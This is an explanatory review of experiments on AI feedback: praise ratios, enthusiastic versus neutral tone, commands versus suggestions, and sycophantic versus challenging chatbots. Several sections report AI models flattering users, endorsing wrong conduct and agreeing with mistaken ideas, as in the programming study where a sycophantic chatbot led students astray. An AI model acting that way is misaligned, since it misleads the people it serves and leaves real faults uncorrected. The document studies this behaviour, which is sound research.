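Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to check her application for a bank loan. The application has nine faults, including a sales forecast that omits January and a budget that omits the rent, and one strength, a clear account of the competition nearby. An assistant told to keep to a ratio of praise to criticism could invent compliments to cover all nine faults, or it could mention only as many faults as one honest compliment allows.

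| Required ratio | Compliments needed to mention all nine faults | Invented compliments among them | Faults it can mention if it invents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3:1 | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| 5:1 | 45 | 44 | 0 |

If an honest assistant had only one compliment to give and needed five for every criticism, it could not tell her about the missing rent. It might get around the rule by splitting the compliment into five or merging the nine faults into one long sentence, but the ratio would then reflect only how it divided its comments. A ratio also counts every comment equally, so praise for the font would help offset a warning that the bank will reject the application.

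Like the feedback sandwich, a ratio fixes the share of praise before anyone has read the work. ASCD's *The Rule of Six* advises school leaders to aim for six positive messages to every negative one, but it also tells them to make their compliments genuine. School leaders can do both only when there is enough to praise.

A teacher can usually find more to praise in a classroom. Among 20 children, somebody is nearly always doing what she asked, so a teacher with a prompting device can raise her ratio by noticing good behaviour she used to overlook. The praise in Cook and colleagues' experiment was specific, and pupils had earned it by behaving as expected. A loan application, however, contains only the strengths its author put there. The assistant can still help by saying that the section on competitors works because it names each café and its prices, which gives the owner a model for the vaguer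 sections. If she then corrects seven of the nine faults, the assistant will have eight things to praise in the next draft, including the competitors section, and two faults to mention. The ratio will be four to one because the draft improved, without anyone aiming for that number.

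## Experiments that change the tone of AI feedback

An assistant that ignores ratios and praises only what deserves it still has to choose a tone. It can tell the café owner about the missing rent with exclamation marks, in a flat sentence or as an order. Researchers can study the effects of tone fairly easily with a language model, because they can ask it for comments in several tones and assign the versions at random. However, a model told to sound kinder often changes its advice too, so the results may reflect differences in the advice as well as the tone.

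### Enthusiasm on top of the same advice

*Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 425 students in a university web design course. As part of their grade, the students wrote multiple-choice questions and other study materials for one another and reviewed each other's work. Before they submitted each material or review, a language model commented on it. Some students always received neutral comments, while others received enthusiastic ones with praise, encouragement and emojis.

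A neutral message might say that a question "is clearly written and addresses a fundamental concept in HTML" and then suggest a simpler phrasing. An enthusiastic one opened with a greeting from "your friendly AI helper", called the question clear and practical, added "Awesome job!", suggested a simpler phrasing and thanked the student for the hard work. Both versions praised a strength and suggested an improvement. The neutral comments resemble the reply that tells the applicant her open day is a strong example, so the experiment tested whether gushing adds anything to feedback of that kind.

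Students rated enthusiastic messages about their own materials higher than neutral ones, with averages of 4.57 and 4.16 stars out of five (d ≈ 0.44). These averages come from only 100 ratings, while students received about 1,400 such messages.

In a survey that 103 students answered, those who received enthusiastic comments such as "Awesome job!" reported less anger than the others (a median of 1.89, against 2.61). They were also less annoyed at having to deal with the model's suggestions, the survey's closest measure of willingness to act. But Alsaiari and colleagues compared eight emotions, including pride and hope, and only anger differed significantly. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if tone had no effect, was 0.013. A common correction for eight comparisons would require a value below about 0.006.

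The finished materials were no better after enthusiastic comments either. They averaged 4.08 on a five-point score combining students' and instructors' ratings, compared with 4.11 after neutral comments. These averages cover nearly 1,500 pieces of work, about four per student. Because work by the same student tends to be similar, a cautious analysis counts each student only once. Even this gives a 95% confidence interval of only about −0.15 to 0.09 points for the benefit of enthusiasm. The upper end is a d of about 0.15, so a medium or large benefit is very unlikely.

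The submission times suggest a reason. Half of the materials came in within 71 seconds of an enthusiastic message and 77 seconds of a neutral one. The enthusiastic messages averaged 279 words and the neutral ones 191, which would take 70 and 48 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A typical student in the enthusiastic group therefore had almost no time left to change anything. When the comments concerned a review of a classmate's work, half of the reviews were submitted within about 3.5 seconds, whichever version the student had received. That is too little time to read the comments, so their tone could have had little effect.

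Alsaiari and colleagues did not count the changes students made. They also had no group without comments, so the experiment can't rule out that neither version improved the materials much. If neither did, the results would show that enthusiasm doesn't get people to use feedback they would otherwise ignore, but not how it affects feedback they already use.

### Kind words after harsh criticism

Yang and colleagues found that participants accepted harsh comments more readily when a positive summary followed. They asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job creating social media content. Some days later, each person received criticism from GPT-4, which had been instructed to be strict and harsh. One letter, for example, was criticized as "excessively informal" and lacking "professional finesse". About half of the participants also received a summary of some 50 words that put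 the same points in a hopeful light. The person who wrote the informal letter read that it was "a promising foundation" and that a more dynamic opening could show more creativity.

| | Harsh criticism alone | Harsh criticism and positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback felt (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Fairness of the feedback (1 to 7) | 5.45 | 6.17 |
| Writers' rating of their own effort and revision (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.62 |
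| Independent raters' score for the new letter (4 to 20) | 13.13 | 13.30 |

People who had read the summary believed they had worked harder and produced a better letter, and the differences in the writers' own ratings are all statistically significant. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the research scored the letters too, but the difference in their scores is not significant. The summary also didn't change people's confidence in their writing, which tended to fall after the criticism with or without kind words.

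To measure how much people revised, Yang and colleagues compared the words in each person's two drafts. They turned each draft into a list of numbers, one for each word, with more weight on distinctive words, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists when one treats them as arrows. Suppose that only two words count. A first draft uses "events" three times and "museum" never, and a second uses "events" three times and "museum" four times. The similarity is (3 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (3 × 5), or 0.6. Two drafts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, so a lower figure means more revision. (The caption of one graph in the paper states the scale the wrong way round.)

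The measure does not account for word order. If the museum applicant moved her open day from the third paragraph to the first and changed nothing else, her similarity would be 1, as if she had ignored the advice. The researchers reached the same conclusions with a second measure, which represents meaning as well as vocabulary, but neither measure shows whether people followed the specific suggestions they received.

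On this measure, the positive summary made no significant difference to how much people revised, but the overall score did. Yang and colleagues told each person that their letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5 among all candidates, with the score chosen at random. People rewrote more after the low score, with similarity averaging 0.81 compared with 0.87 after the high score (a d of about 0.5). They also felt worse after the low score.

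The score is the part of this experiment most like the flattering assistant's verdict. Because scores were random, many writers of weak letters got a 4 out of 5, which suggested that they were nearly finished. A 4 reduced revision, as the simple gap theory of motivation predicts, even though the same detailed, harsh criticism followed it. But the low scores were also random, so some of the people who rewrote the most may have had good letters to begin with. The extra rewriting did not produce significantly better letters.

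The kind summary didn't weaken the effect of the low score. Yang and colleagues suggest using the two together, so that writers see how much they need to improve without feeling attacked, and none of their results contradict this. This implies that developers can combine an honest verdict with a friendly tone.

Some features of the design could have hidden an effect of the summary. Participants had to lengthen their letters to at least 280 words, so even someone whom harsh criticism had put off entirely would still have had to add 30 words. The summary also repeated some of the advice, so it added information as well as warmth. And the researchers didn't tell participants until the end that an AI had written the comments.

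A few participants did react to harshness as critics of blunt feedback would expect. One, with a low score and no summary, felt attacked and changed only a few things. Another ignored the rudest parts, but also disagreed with the advice. Yang and colleagues sorted all 137 explanations of why people had or hadn't revised, and put five under tone and 13 under emotion. The largest group, with 38, was about whether the feedback was fair and constructive. People's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but these don't suggest that most participants were thinking about tone.

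### Praise in place of correction

Both of those experiments added kind words to the advice. But in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), every message had to fit into three to five sentences, so praise took up room that an explanation could have used.

In one experiment, 321 Japanese pupils aged 15 and 16 answered seven multiple-choice biology questions as holiday homework. The researchers had GPT-5 write six versions of feedback in advance for every possible answer. The standard version told pupils whether they were right and explained the reasoning they had missed, without giving the answer away. The other five each put more emphasis on one element, such as praise, a checklist of steps or a glimpse of university biology. The system picked a version at random for each question, and pupils kept trying until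 they answered correctly.

One question was about how the body responds to low blood sugar. When a pupil chose a pathway with the wrong nerve signal and hormone, the standard version pointed out the incorrect combination and explained that the body needs to raise its blood sugar. The praise version called thinking of the pancreas "an excellent perspective".

Among pupils who had answered wrongly, 64.2% got the question right on their next attempt after the standard version, compared with 48.6% after the praise version. Pupils also trusted the praise version less. Their odds of agreeing that the feedback was trustworthy were 0.58 times those for the standard version (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.83). They didn't rate the praise version significantly higher on any other measure, such as how easy it was to understand or how well it was worded.

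These are the worst results for praise in any of the experiments on tone, but they depend heavily on how Furuhashi and colleagues instructed the model. For the praise version, they asked for warm, enthusiastic celebration, suggested phrases such as "This part is perfectly understood", and told the model not to elaborate on missing content. As a result, 20 of the 37 praise messages contained no concrete guidance about what to revise, whereas every message in the other five versions contained some. Only two praise messages explicitly pointed out an error, compared with 28 standard ones.

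The experiment therefore shows what pupils lose when praise replaces a correction. It can't show that praise distracts pupils from a correction, because many of them received none. Praise replacing correction is a realistic danger with chat assistants, and the result may understate it. The biology pupils knew they were wrong because the system asked them to try again, whereas an applicant whose assistant calls her letter superb gets no such hint.

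Other additions besides praise also went with worse answers. Pupils who received a checklist of concrete steps did slightly worse than those who received praise, with 46.9% right on the next attempt, although they rated the checklist messages well. The figure was 52.1% for the version with university biology. In such short messages, anything that competes with a plain account of the mistake may reduce accuracy. These versions may also help more in the long run, which the researchers didn't test.

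Furuhashi and colleagues excluded 29 messages that indirectly revealed the answer, because the standard version did this more often than the praise version and a pupil given the answer will get it right. The gap is a little larger with those messages included (65.7% against 46.6%), so the exclusion doesn't explain the gap.

Furuhashi and colleagues grouped the pupils by personality and found that the group with low extraversion and relatively high neuroticism gave praise comparatively low ratings for clarity. They warn against reading this as a fixed preference, but the result fits the finding that inflated praise can backfire with children who have low self-esteem.

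### Suggestions and commands

Tone also includes how much choice a comment leaves the user. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, 158 people in the United States talked to a chatbot while imagining that they were about to do something unwise. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure had resolved to eat better but now wanted a fast-food meal. In others, people planned to buy a large television, water the garden with a hose or skip voting.

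The chatbot then gave some participants a command, such as "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke." It told others that it respected their choice, then made a polite suggestion, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". Neither version included praise. Each participant went through two scenarios, so the percentages in the table are shares of answers, not people.

| | Commands | Polite suggestions |
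|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Would change their plan | 11% | 33% |
| Unmoved | 52% | 27% |

The difference in persuasiveness is large (d = 0.81), and the pattern fits reactance theory. One participant admitted that the chatbot was right but wanted to watch television just to spite it. Commands were especially unpersuasive on matters such as travel and voting, where the chatbot asked for a sacrifice for society's benefit.

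Still, participants on average did not find even the polite suggestions persuasive, rating them below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Several called them bland, and one expected to forget the message. Polite suggestions also did no better than commands at making people stop and think. Cox and colleagues also tried a third style, in which the chatbot blurted out its disapproval and then corrected itself ("Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh"). Participants found it more surprising than the polite style and about as irritating as the commands, and its persuasiveness fell between the two.

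The published examples of polite messages often include a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, whereas the commands only state what to do and what not to do. Some of the polite messages' advantage may therefore come from the reasons rather than the politeness. The bigger limitation is that the hamburger was imaginary, so it was easy to forgo. The one-in-three figure comes from what people wrote about their intentions, which one researcher sorted without knowing which chatbot they had used. In the survey of ICLR reviewers, far more people had intended to revise than said they had done so, even though they had real reviews to improve.

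As far as stated intentions can show, then, a developer who removes "superb" should keep "you could".

### What people like and what they carry out

*AI, Expert or Peer?* shows most clearly how opinions of feedback relate to its use. In the study, 273 trainee teachers at a German university each read one of 30 feedback messages about a learning goal for a mathematics lesson. The goal asked pupils to recognise a right-angled triangle and understand the theorem of Pythagoras. It broke three rules for writing such goals, for example by combining several aims in one sentence. Experts wrote ten of the messages, fellow students wrote ten and ChatGPT wrote ten, all from the same instructions. The trainees rated their message without knowing who had written it, and then rewrote the goal.

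The researchers also graded every message on features such as how specific it was, whether it explained its suggestions and how positive it sounded. Trainees rated more positive messages as fairer and more useful, but were no more likely to act on them. Instructional features, such as specificity and explanation, were also associated with higher ratings, and were most strongly associated with the share of suggestions that trainees carried out. After accounting for message quality, the researchers found that a trainee's opinion of a message did not predict whether the trainee would use it.

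Similarly, trainees thought ChatGPT's messages were fairer and more useful when they mistook them for a human's, but they were no more likely to follow them. If trainees' opinion of feedback mattered much for whether they acted on it, we would expect them to have followed these messages at least slightly more often.

The link between quality and uptake is a correlation across 30 messages, and the analysis of uptake covers only 160 of the trainees. The task also removed much of what makes criticism hard to accept. The trainees hadn't written the faulty goal, so they had no pride to protect, and the researchers asked them to carry out the suggestions even if they disagreed.

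Other research points the same way, though only summaries of it were available. *AI, Expert or Peer?* cites a 2026 study by Weidlich and colleagues in which students' opinions of feedback varied with its tone, while the quality of their revisions varied with how well targeted and instructive it was. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) reports Lipnevich and Smith's finding that students improved their essays after detailed comments, whether they thought the comments came from an instructor or a computer, and that specific comments mattered more than praise or grades. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neither praise nor blame significantly improved people's writing, though praise improved their attitudes.

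People's behavior in such experiments can change, however. Morris and Maes gave 148 people a tutorial in programming simple graphics, with comments that the same language model wrote from the same instructions. The mix of encouragement and correction was the same for everyone, but some people read that the comments came from an AI and others that they came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed the comments came from a human spent more time on the tutorial than people who received comments labeled as AI after the same delay (d = 0.61).

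That difference falls just short of significance after the researchers' planned correction. It also compares only the people who believed the human label with everyone in the AI group, and people who believe such a label may differ from those who don't. Almost half of the participants in the human group didn't believe it, and they wrote simpler programs and spent less time than people who knew their comments came from an AI. Morris and Maes suspect that people put in less effort when a relationship seems fake. They didn't test praise, but if they are right, an assistant whose warmth seems fake may do worse than a plainer one.

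### How much the null results rule out

How much a non-significant result means depends partly on the experiment's power, the chance that it will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, the smallest effect that reaches this power is approximately:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

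The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance, and adding the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. In Yang and colleagues' study, 74 people received the positive summary and 63 didn't, so the square root is 0.171 and d is 0.48.

In the trial by Meyer and colleagues, summarised by Chen, Haldar and colleagues, a whole set of AI comments improved revisions by only 0.19. Yang and colleagues could expect to detect an effect of tone alone only if it were two and a half times that size, which would be a large effect for 50 kind words.

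| True effect of tone (d) | Chance that an experiment with groups of 74 and 63 detects it | People needed in each group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9% | 1,570 |
| 0.19 | 20% | 435 |
| 0.30 | 42% | 175 |
| 0.48 | 80% | 69 |

The confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. Calculated from the published averages, the summary's effect on the quality of the letters was a d of about 0.06, with an interval from roughly −0.28 to 0.40. The kind words might have made the letters noticeably worse, or improved them more than twice as much as a full set of AI comments improved the pupils' essays.

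Naveed and Fain's experiment on emails, which varied the assistant's agreement as well as its manner, is not decisive either. Each of its four groups had about 50 members, so a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Each person worked on two emails, which makes slightly smaller effects detectable. People rewrote the largest share of their text with the objective assistant and the smallest with the mildly sycophantic one, but the differences in this share between the four versions were not significant. Revision also did not fall steadily as flattery rose, since people added slightly more words with the strongly sycophantic assistant than with the mild one.

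The result from Alsaiari and colleagues deserves the most weight because their interval excludes all but small benefits. However, it applies to enthusiasm in a compulsory course, among students who barely paused to read. All of these experiments are compatible with praise having a small harm, a small benefit for people who do read their feedback, or a larger benefit for people who are close to giving up.

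Most of the experiments that measured revision required everyone to keep working, as Meyer and colleagues' trial did, so they would miss people who give up even with many more participants. Only the web design students could submit their work unchanged, and nobody counted how many did.

The table compares the experiments by what the researchers changed. "No clear difference" means the difference was not statistically significant. The last row is correlational because the researchers assigned whole messages at random and then looked at which features were associated with uptake.

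| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Feeling | Intention | Action | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsaiari and colleagues | Enthusiasm, emojis and thanks, in longer messages | Named strengths and specific suggestions | Higher ratings, less anger | Not measured | Changes not counted | No clear difference (4.08 with enthusiasm, 4.11 without) |
| Yang and colleagues, summary | A positive summary after harsh criticism | The criticism | More positive; feedback seemed fairer | Not measured | No clear difference in amount of revision | No clear difference |
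| Yang and colleagues, score | 2 out of 5 instead of 4 out of 5 | The harshness of the criticism | More negative | Not measured | More revision | No clear difference |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | Praise, often in place of correction | The questions, the model and the limit of five sentences | Less trust | Not measured | Everyone had to try again | Fewer correct second answers (48.6%, against 64.2%) |
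| Cox and colleagues | Polite suggestions instead of commands | The scenario and the recommended behaviour, without praise | Less anger, less threat to freedom | More people meant to change (33%, against 11%) | Not measured | Not measured |
| *AI, Expert or Peer?* | The message, including how positive and how instructive it was | The learning goal and the task | Positive messages seemed fairer and more useful | No separate result for tone | More uptake of instructive messages, not of positive ones | Not measured |

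## Experiments that make AI advice more or less agreeable

If an assistant tells the museum applicant that her letter is "not ready" instead of "ready to send", she has to accept that she misjudged it, which is harder than accepting a cooler tone. Most of the experiments on tone did not change the assistant's judgement. Other studies have, usually by comparing an AI that sides with users with one that questions or contradicts them. Apart from Naveed and Fain's experiment on emails, these studies concern quarrels, opinions, money and computer code, so they apply to feedback on writing only by analogy.

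### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approve of what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another language model then picked out the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

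The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This sounds like a relative increase, but it is almost certainly a gap in percentage points. On the open-ended requests, people approved 39% of the time, and the published graph labels each model with its difference from that baseline, which averages 48. On the Reddit posts, people approved 0% of the time, because Cheng and colleagues had selected the posts that way, and the models approved 51% of the time. Nothing can be 49% more than zero, whereas the average of the two gaps is 49.5. The two readings give very different pictures of the open-ended requests:

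| Reading of "48% more" | People approve | Models approve |
|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | 39% | 58% |
| Percentage points | 39% | 87% |

On the second reading, models approved more than twice as often as people. Both rates leave out replies that didn't take a side. Those were the majority of a typical model's replies, so the 87% doesn't mean models approve of nearly everything.

People who judge strangers on Reddit may also be harsher than a friend would be. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng objects that highly rated online comments may not reflect ordinary social life, where people are sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues report that their Reddit result held when they used verdicts from paid online workers instead.

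Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, made a fairer comparison by having either ChatGPT or another participant advise people in live chats about the same decision. ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Ordinary people evidently flatter one another a good deal, but the 40-point gap is not much smaller than the one Cheng and colleagues found.

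### Telling people they were in the wrong

In two of their three experiments, which had 1,605 participants between them, Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine they had written one of four Reddit posts. Participants didn't know that the forum had condemned the author. Some read an AI reply that endorsed the author's behaviour, and others read one that disapproved of it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or a disapproving AI for eight turns.

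Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how average ratings after the endorsing AI differed from those after the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
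| Imagined dispute, "AI" or "human" adviser | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those given the disapproving AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the endorsing one. Writing an apology in a survey is easier than apologising in person, but it is closer to action than choosing a number on a rating scale.

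Participants preferred the endorsing AI to the disapproving one. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live chats, disapproval raised willingness to repair by roughly half a point and lowered the quality rating by about the same amount. Feedback can therefore change what people intend to do even when they like it less. But people who prefer the endorsing AI may consult it instead about their next quarrel.

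In the first experiment, participants read replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style didn't significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of endorsement on either. The second experiment found the same for whether participants believed the adviser was a human or an AI, although they thought better of the replies when they believed a human had written them. Making an assistant less gushing without changing its verdicts would therefore probably leave most of the influence of those verdicts in place.

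The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval, because there was no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an extra experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, and they were no worse at considering that person's point of view. These outcomes differ from a willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that disapproval caused much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If so, an assistant that stops calling the applicant's letter ready, but never tells her it isn't, may change little.

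The sycophantic replies were also significantly less likely than the disapproving ones to mention the other person's perspective, so the two groups received different information as well as different verdicts.

Apologising is not always the right response. For the Reddit disputes, the forum's verdict provides some standard for judging who was at fault. But nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so the disapproving AI may have led some people to make apologies they didn't owe.

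### Following advice and following good advice

An experiment that only counts how many people follow an AI's advice will tend to favour flattery, because flattering advice requires no change and is therefore easy to follow. For example, someone who is told she behaved well can follow the advice by doing nothing, while someone who is told she behaved badly might follow it by apologising.

The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 people in four groups for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI about matters such as work, habits and relationships, and the fourth group had none. People who talked to the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people in the other two AI groups. But the researchers chose topics in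 which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic AI supported the user's view, so people who intended to follow its advice may simply have intended to do what they were already doing or planning.

For feedback on a draft, a more useful measure is the share of real faults that the user ends up correcting:

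share of faults corrected = share of faults the assistant mentions × share of those comments the user acts on

Suppose a flattering assistant mentions one of the nine faults in the café owner's loan application, and owners act on 90% of such comments. An honest assistant mentions all nine, and owners, somewhat discouraged, act on 40%. Owners then correct 10% of the faults (1/9 × 0.9) with the flattering assistant and 40% with the honest one, although they are more than twice as likely to act on any given comment from the flattering assistant. They would have to ignore nine out of ten honest comments before the two assistants led to the same number of corrections. This assumes that the honest assistant's comments are correct. If it also reported faults that didn't exist, following its advice could make the application worse.

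*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much people relied on an AI and whether its advice was good. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to each repair two faulty programs, one with each of two chatbots. One program predicted incomes and the other wine quality, and the researchers had planted four errors in each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on what the student had misunderstood. The more sycophantic one also had instructions to go along with the student's ideas. The other didn't have those instructions and usually corrected the student's ideas.

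The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that students achieved:

improvement = (student's score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

| | More sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work spent relying on irrelevant or incorrect advice | 47% | 3% |
| Improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |

Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, so a simple count of advice followed would have shown little difference between them. The 4.8% improvement was not statistically significant. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken theory, took its agreement as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several turns trying to get irrelevant code to run.

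Correction didn't put most students off. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and felt more mentally engaged with the less sycophantic one. Only 7 of the 24 noticed a difference related to agreement. Corrections can be worded in a friendly way. In the researchers' illustration, the less sycophantic chatbot calls the student's idea great, then says the idea has misconceptions to correct. But one student, who was sure that a model with only six features couldn't be overfitting (fitting the quirks of its data too closely), ignored the chatbot's correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

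The study had only 24 students and their results were very uneven, so the true difference in improvement could be much smaller than 44 points. The notes on each student's misunderstandings came from a model that had seen the solutions, so the less sycophantic chatbot was better informed than an ordinary assistant would be. The errors also came from the researchers rather than the students, so students had less pride at stake than someone getting feedback on their own cover letter.

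Bo and colleagues had students write down their theories before opening the chat because, in earlier trials, people had asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". Those questions gave the two chatbots no view to agree with, so they behaved much alike. Naveed and Fain found something similar when they tested models' feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work. When users added that they really liked the work, an ordinary assistant's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. For a version instructed to put accuracy first, the figure was 65.2%. It would be 50% if the remark had no effect. An applicant may get a more honest reply if she doesn't mention that she thinks her letter is finished.

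### Advice before a decision

An AI can be somewhat sycophantic and still change people's minds. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, or how much tax somebody owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or discussed the decision with an AI for about three minutes. One version of the AI imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and the other had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

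The ordinary AI was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher choice, such as sending more money, with people who leaned towards a lower one. The figures for this comparison are in standard deviations.

| | Change among people leaning higher | Change among people leaning lower | Gap between the groups |
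|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary AI | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic AI | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary AI moved both groups away from their initial leanings and closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one made no significant difference compared with no AI. However, 82% of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had predicted that a sycophantic AI would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

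Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI's opposing arguments influenced people more because people were most likely to have missed those arguments. In support, they found that the ordinary AI reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions with a correct answer. It also made people more certain of their choices. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. For decisions without a correct answer, such as how generous to be, moving away from a first leaning isn't necessarily an improvement.

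The researchers also rated each conversation for agreement and for flattering language. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best, and flattering language predicted them worst. Nobody varied these features separately, so this is a correlation, but it is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that style mattered little. This suggests the applicant will revise more if the assistant mentions the missing museum, whether or not it also compliments her.

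In Maier and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people rated AI advice highly, but their donations did not differ significantly from those of people who got no advice. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, talking to another person or getting no advice. People rated ChatGPT's advice as far better than human advice (d = 0.89) and found ChatGPT more trustworthy (d = 0.92). Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences is significant.

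ChatGPT's advice may still have caused a sizeable drop in donations, because the difference between its advice and no advice has a 95% confidence interval from about −£10.30 to £1.10, calculated from the published intervals. Maier and colleagues also didn't vary sycophancy, and only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human.

Their study suggests why people might like advice and still ignore it. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers think it had adjusted to what users wanted. What people planned to give before the chat strongly predicted what they gave afterwards, and advice close to a person's plan leaves them little to change.

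### When agreement lowers trust

People don't always trust an AI more for agreeing with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants answered each question and then gave a final answer after a chance to check with an AI, which was compulsory for the first question and optional for the other two. Half were given standard ChatGPT, and half were given a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the AI and adopted its answer all three times, compared with 29 of 50 in the group with the agreeable version.

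Even the 29 who stayed with the agreeing AI didn't necessarily trust it, because following it only meant keeping the answer they already had. Half of the participants never learned the correct answers. Sixteen of them followed the agreeing AI throughout, but 15 of those 16 said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate.

Carro's agreeing AI was exaggerated. Carro also excluded 70 people, some because the AI had mistakenly put accuracy first, so the final sample saw sycophancy in its most blatant form. Among people who used this AI, rated trust fell significantly only in the group that learned the correct answers, so they may have been reacting more to its errors than to its sycophancy.

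The combination of agreement and compliments may make people suspicious of an AI. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The AI either shifted to the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either complimented them or stayed neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the AI seemed, from 1 to 7.

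| | AI adopts the user's view | AI presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| In a neutral manner | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The AI that gave compliments seemed more authentic when it presented both sides than when it agreed with the user, but the reverse was true for the AI that gave none. One participant compared the version that agreed and gave compliments to a "yes man". Another, who had talked to the version that agreed without compliments, thought it had agreed because the participant's points were good.

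The differences are under half a point on a seven-point scale, and participants barely noticed the compliments. They rated the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang estimated the effect on trust indirectly, through perceived authenticity. They also found that compliments could raise trust by making the AI seem more like a person. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless found a similar pattern. Endorsement raised people's belief in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral.

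If these results hold for feedback on work, removing only part of the flattery could backfire. An assistant that drops "superb" but keeps "ready to send" makes the same mistake but is more believable. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project that distinguishes flattering language from answers that drift towards the user's beliefs. The researchers are varying both to study how much people rely on the AI and how good their decisions are.

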